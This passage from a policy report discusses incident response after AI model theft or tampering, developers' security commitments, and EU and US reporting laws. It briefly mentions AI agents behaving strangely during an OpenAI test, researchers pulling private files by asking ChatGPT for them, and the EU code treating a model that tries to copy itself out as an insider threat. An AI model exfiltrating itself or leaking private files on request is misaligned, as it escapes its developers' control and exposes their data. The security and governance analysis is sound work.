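Choosing the date to restore from is difficult because an intrusion often begins before its first visible sign. An earlier copy is more likely to be clean, but restoring it discards more genuine repairs and may bring back the flaw that let the intruder in, which Larkfield has to fix before it reconnects the system. Digests help narrow the choice if Larkfield stored them where the intruder could not edit them. Practice also helps, because a company that has never restored its whole product from backup will probably discover a missing file when it has to recover from a break-in.

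This process cannot recover a copied model. If Larkfield knows someone has its weights, it can train a replacement as different from the original as it can afford, replace its filters, and watch for attacks that look rehearsed.

### When to take the system offline

Copying alone is rarely a reason to switch off the product. Larkfield should block the outbound connection if the thief is still copying. Once the thief has finished, an outage would hurt the nurses without getting the model back.

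The decision is different when the intruder may have changed the assistant's answers. Suppose an altered assistant would cause 20 dangerous mistakes a day across all the hospitals, and nurses without any assistant would make two more a day than they do now. If *p* is the chance that someone has altered the assistant, leaving it on adds an expected 20 × *p* dangerous mistakes a day, while switching it off adds 2. Switching it off is therefore better whenever *p* is above 10%.

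Larkfield will not know these numbers precisely, but they are a reason not to wait for proof. If the intruder could write to the store that holds the instructions, and Larkfield cannot yet compare them with a clean copy, a 10% suspicion is not hard to reach. If the product only helped people write birthday cards, the same suspicion might justify leaving it on for an afternoon.

Larkfield could avoid a full shutdown by running an older model on separate machines, or by letting the assistant look up doses in a fixed table but not calculate them. A company whose assistant can send emails or delete files could turn off those tools and leave the chat running. In each case, the company has to set up the fallback before a break-in, on systems the intruder can't reach with the same keys.

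Investigators sometimes prefer to leave an intruder alone for a while, because a sudden shutdown reveals that the company has noticed and can destroy evidence in the machines' memory. This may be acceptable while the intruder is on an isolated test server, but it is much harder to justify when the intruder is on a system whose answers nurses are acting on.

Someone also needs the authority to pause and restart work. In June, on-call staff at OpenAI looked into the agents' strange activity and advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. In its incident report, OpenAI promises to settle in advance who can pause work, isolate systems, notify those affected and approve a restart. Larkfield should let whoever is on duty pause work, even overnight, and should not punish that person for a false alarm. The restart can wait for someone more senior, who should ask to see the digests.

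## What developers have promised and what the law requires

AI companies mostly decide for themselves which of these controls to adopt. Many have published policies that tie security to how dangerous their models could be, and Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that issued or updated one in 2025. Most are voluntary, but the European Union, California and New York have made parts of them law.

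### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards, including safeguards against theft, if a model reached certain abilities, such as giving real help with a biological weapon. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate protection.

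In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped that wording. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ a lot on security. Anthropic recommends that developers reach roughly SL4, RAND's level for stopping most state-sponsored groups, for a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic itself promises security at least as strong as its May 2025 protections, which it designed to stop criminal gangs and untargeted state attacks.

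It also recommends SL4 for a model that could do the work of all its researchers. Its own plan for that case is to complete research projects on extreme security and keep thorough records of its AI development.

Anthropic (2026) explained the change mainly by arguing that a developer that stops on its own to improve its security may fall behind less careful ones and then have less influence on how safe AI is. Anthropic also found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic also cited RAND's view that SL5 was not yet possible. RAND did not say the same of SL4, a lower level, so its view does little to explain the change to SL4.

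The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since that would trigger expensive measures or a pause.

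Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research and is clearly ahead of everyone else. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards that Anthropic does not yet match. Neither promise applies if several companies are about equally advanced and some are careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it is worried about.

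### Which attackers Anthropic leaves out

In May 2025, the month its stricter protections took effect, Anthropic made what it called a minor revision, which narrowed the range of attackers they were meant to stop. The exclusions had covered only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and Anthropic extended them to all sophisticated insiders and anyone inside the company whom a state had compromised.

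Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft. It added that few employees would be able to steal the weights. But a single thief who publishes the weights gives everyone an unguarded model, and Anthropic cannot recall a published file the way it can repair a jailbreak.

Anthropic promises to take security measures, but it doesn't promise that they will work. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, Anthropic (2026) writes that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". No company could honestly guarantee that nobody will ever steal from it, but without such a guarantee, somebody could steal Claude's weights without Anthropic having broken its policy.

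The main security goal in Anthropic's roadmap is to complete a strong majority of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but it might not complete these security improvements until several months after the models they are meant to protect arrive.

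### Who checks Anthropic's promises

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether the report is adequate. If the case for going ahead depends largely on competitors' models being risky too, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, must also approve the report.

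Anthropic must get an outside review of the report only if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. The Trust can request a review at any time. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the safeguards work. thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety but decides for itself what counts as one.

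One of the roadmap's completed goals was to explore a prototype of Anthropic's research systems under extreme security, including isolated networks and matching physical protection. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that the company moved the deadline for the first phase from May to September to free staff for more urgent security work. In October it reported that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal, although it had not focused on the physical protection. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these details, but an outside examiner might have rated the result lower.

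Tighter security can make a company harder to check. Until July 2026, all Anthropic staff with ordinary clearance were entitled to read the company's unredacted Risk Reports. Anthropic now guarantees access for only about 200 employees, because some of the information is very sensitive and the company is growing. That should reduce leaks, but it leaves fewer people who could notice if the company broke a promise.

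### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets security requirements for two levels of capability. A model that reaches the "High" level needs strong controls before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The framework describes kinds of controls, such as access management and layered defences, but does not link them to any of RAND's grades of attacker. A group of OpenAI staff reviews the safeguards and advises the company's leaders, who make the decision. A board committee oversees the process.

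Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 uses RAND's security levels. It recommends SL2 for a model that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for one that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate that research. SL2 is meant to stop only a lone professional attacker, so Google DeepMind's target for a model that could help with biological weapons is lower than Anthropic's.

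Google DeepMind also presents its levels as recommendations for the whole industry, because one company's security helps society less if others lose similar models. Anthropic's new policy is similar in this respect. Neither company has unconditionally promised to reach SL4.

### Legal duties in Europe and two American states

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. It presumes a model belongs in this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These developers must provide an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, and they must report serious incidents.

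The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explains how a company can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral have signed, while Meta refused. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, which must include insiders and non-state outsiders. The code treats a model that tries to copy itself out as an insider threat. It exempts a model from the security commitment if a more capable model is free to download, which is close to what sceptics of strict security argue.

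California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect in January 2027. The main duties in both laws apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, so neither would cover a company like Larkfield.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
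|---|---|---|---|
| **What the company must secure** | The model and its infrastructure, with the most detailed measures for weights | Unreleased weights | Much the same as in California |
| **Break-ins it must report** | Serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model, including copying of weights | Access to weights, or changing or copying them, if this results in death or injury | Much the same as in California |
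| **Who receives the report** | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The state government |
| **Deadline** | 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

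The penalties differ widely. In Europe, the maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. On 2 August 2026, shortly after the July break-ins at OpenAI and Hugging Face, the European Commission gained the power to impose these fines.

California law defines a reportable break-in narrowly, as one that has injured someone, so a report would come too late to warn anybody. If a foreign intelligence service copied a leading model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under that part of the law.

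Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures its weights, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer does not follow it. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but the developer still decides what to promise. Anthropic meets such legal requirements partly through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so breaking a promise in its main policy would not automatically break the law. Enforcement also gives companies a reason to put as little as possible in the legally binding document.

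### A theft of source code under each rule

Suppose an intruder copies all of a large AI developer's source code, including its training methods and the rules of its safety filters, but takes no weights or user data.

California law would not require a report of the code theft, because its definition of a reportable break-in covers only weights. New York law probably would not require one either. Either state might require a report later if someone used the code to cause a catastrophe. Laws on personal data would not apply, because the intruder took no personal data.

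The EU's position is less clear. The code of practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches that involve the company's model, such as copying the weights. A company could argue that a theft of source code does not involve the model, though that argument would be weaker for a break-in like the one at OpenAI in July, where the researchers read private files by asking ChatGPT for them. A company that wanted to stay on good terms with the AI Office would probably report a source code theft within the five days, but it might not break the rules by keeping quiet.

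American investors may have a better claim to be told about a break-in than the government does. A rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 requires publicly traded companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that it would matter to a reasonable investor. The theft of a leading developer's training methods might well qualify. The rule applies to Google's parent company and Meta, and would apply to OpenAI and Anthropic once their shares were listed. But the company itself first decides what is material, and a theft can endanger users without affecting the share price, for example if the thieves take a filter that would cost very little to replace.

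Neither state law would require OpenAI to report a break-in like the one at its staff forum in 2023.

### Questions from Congress

Members of Congress have asked AI companies for some of this information. On 30 April 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine of them. According to the Office of Senator Banks (2026), the senators asked how the companies detect Chinese espionage and manage insider threats, and whether they could stop Chinese agents from stealing their models. They also asked whether the companies had policies to notify the government when they detect security threats. The senators probably would not have needed to ask about notification if federal law clearly required it.

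Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House select committee on China, wrote on 30 September to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked them about every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their model weights, and about their defences. He warned that a theft of weights by China could wipe out America's lead in AI, and that one by a hostile group could endanger all of humanity (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a translated Reuters report).

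The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, and no answers to Khanna are publicly known. His party was in the minority, so he had no power to compel them to answer. They may have answered him privately, which would be reasonable, since a public list of failed attacks could help the next attacker.

His question about attempts is a good one because a company that has never lost its weights can truthfully report no thefts, while the number and type of attempts would show how hard people are trying to steal them. However, a company could fully answer a question about weights without mentioning stolen code. OpenAI, for example, could have said that the July break-in never reached the weights, which by all accounts is true.

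### Mandatory or voluntary standards

Anthropic's reason for weakening its promise is also one of the better arguments for regulation. If a company would fall behind by being much more careful than its competitors, a rule that binds all of them could let each spend more on security without losing ground. Anthropic accepts this, and writes that having outside bodies govern all the relevant developers would probably be the best way to carry out its recommendations. Williams and Freund think that, by this reasoning, Anthropic should be pushing harder for stronger rules. In October, Anthropic set itself deadlines for two new policy proposals, including one on how governments can support independent evaluators with deeper access to AI companies.

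Khanna told Reuters that he knows the people who run these companies and that they cannot be trusted. Competition tempts even decent executives to spend too little on security, so there is reason to want binding rules even without sharing his distrust.

Supporters of voluntary policies can point to some success. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea and led Anthropic's rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a promise can be useful without being unbreakable, because a company will work hard to avoid the embarrassment of falling short. Anthropic did introduce its stricter protections in 2025, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of its first one. But embarrassment is a weaker incentive if a company can change the promise before it falls due. Williams and Freund fear that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken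 their own policies, though they still prefer an honest policy to a strict one that nobody would follow.

Another advantage of company policies is that they are easier to amend than laws. Anthropic found that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid. A law written in 2024 might have said little about attacks by AI agents, and if it had required SL5, companies probably could not have complied. A law can avoid part of this problem by naming the attackers a company must be able to stop and letting the company choose the methods, as the EU's code largely does.

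President Trump prefers voluntary standards, and said in September that technology executives had agreed to adopt some. He has stressed the need to stay ahead of China. That need is a reasonable objection to rules that slow research, but a much weaker objection to rules against theft, because those would help protect the US lead.

Any threshold based on a model's abilities can discourage a company from finding out what its model can do. Anthropic had this problem with its own policy, and a legal threshold with large fines might make it worse. California and New York avoid it by basing their thresholds on computing power and revenue, which are much harder to argue about. The drawback is that their laws can cover a company whose models are fairly harmless or miss one that has a dangerous model.

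A duty to report thefts is easier to defend than a duty to reach a particular security level, because it requires no agreement about SL4 and little work from developers unless something has been stolen. The same attackers often try several developers, so the report could go confidentially to an agency able to warn the others. TeamPCP's malware, for example, reached Mistral and OpenAI within a day or so.

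Such a duty would still have to let companies correct their first reports without being punished for the mistakes, since first reports are often wrong, as Fireworks' customers found. It would also have to require decent logs, because a company that keeps poor ones would have less to report. And the agency would hold detailed information about weaknesses at every leading AI developer, which foreign intelligence services would want to obtain.
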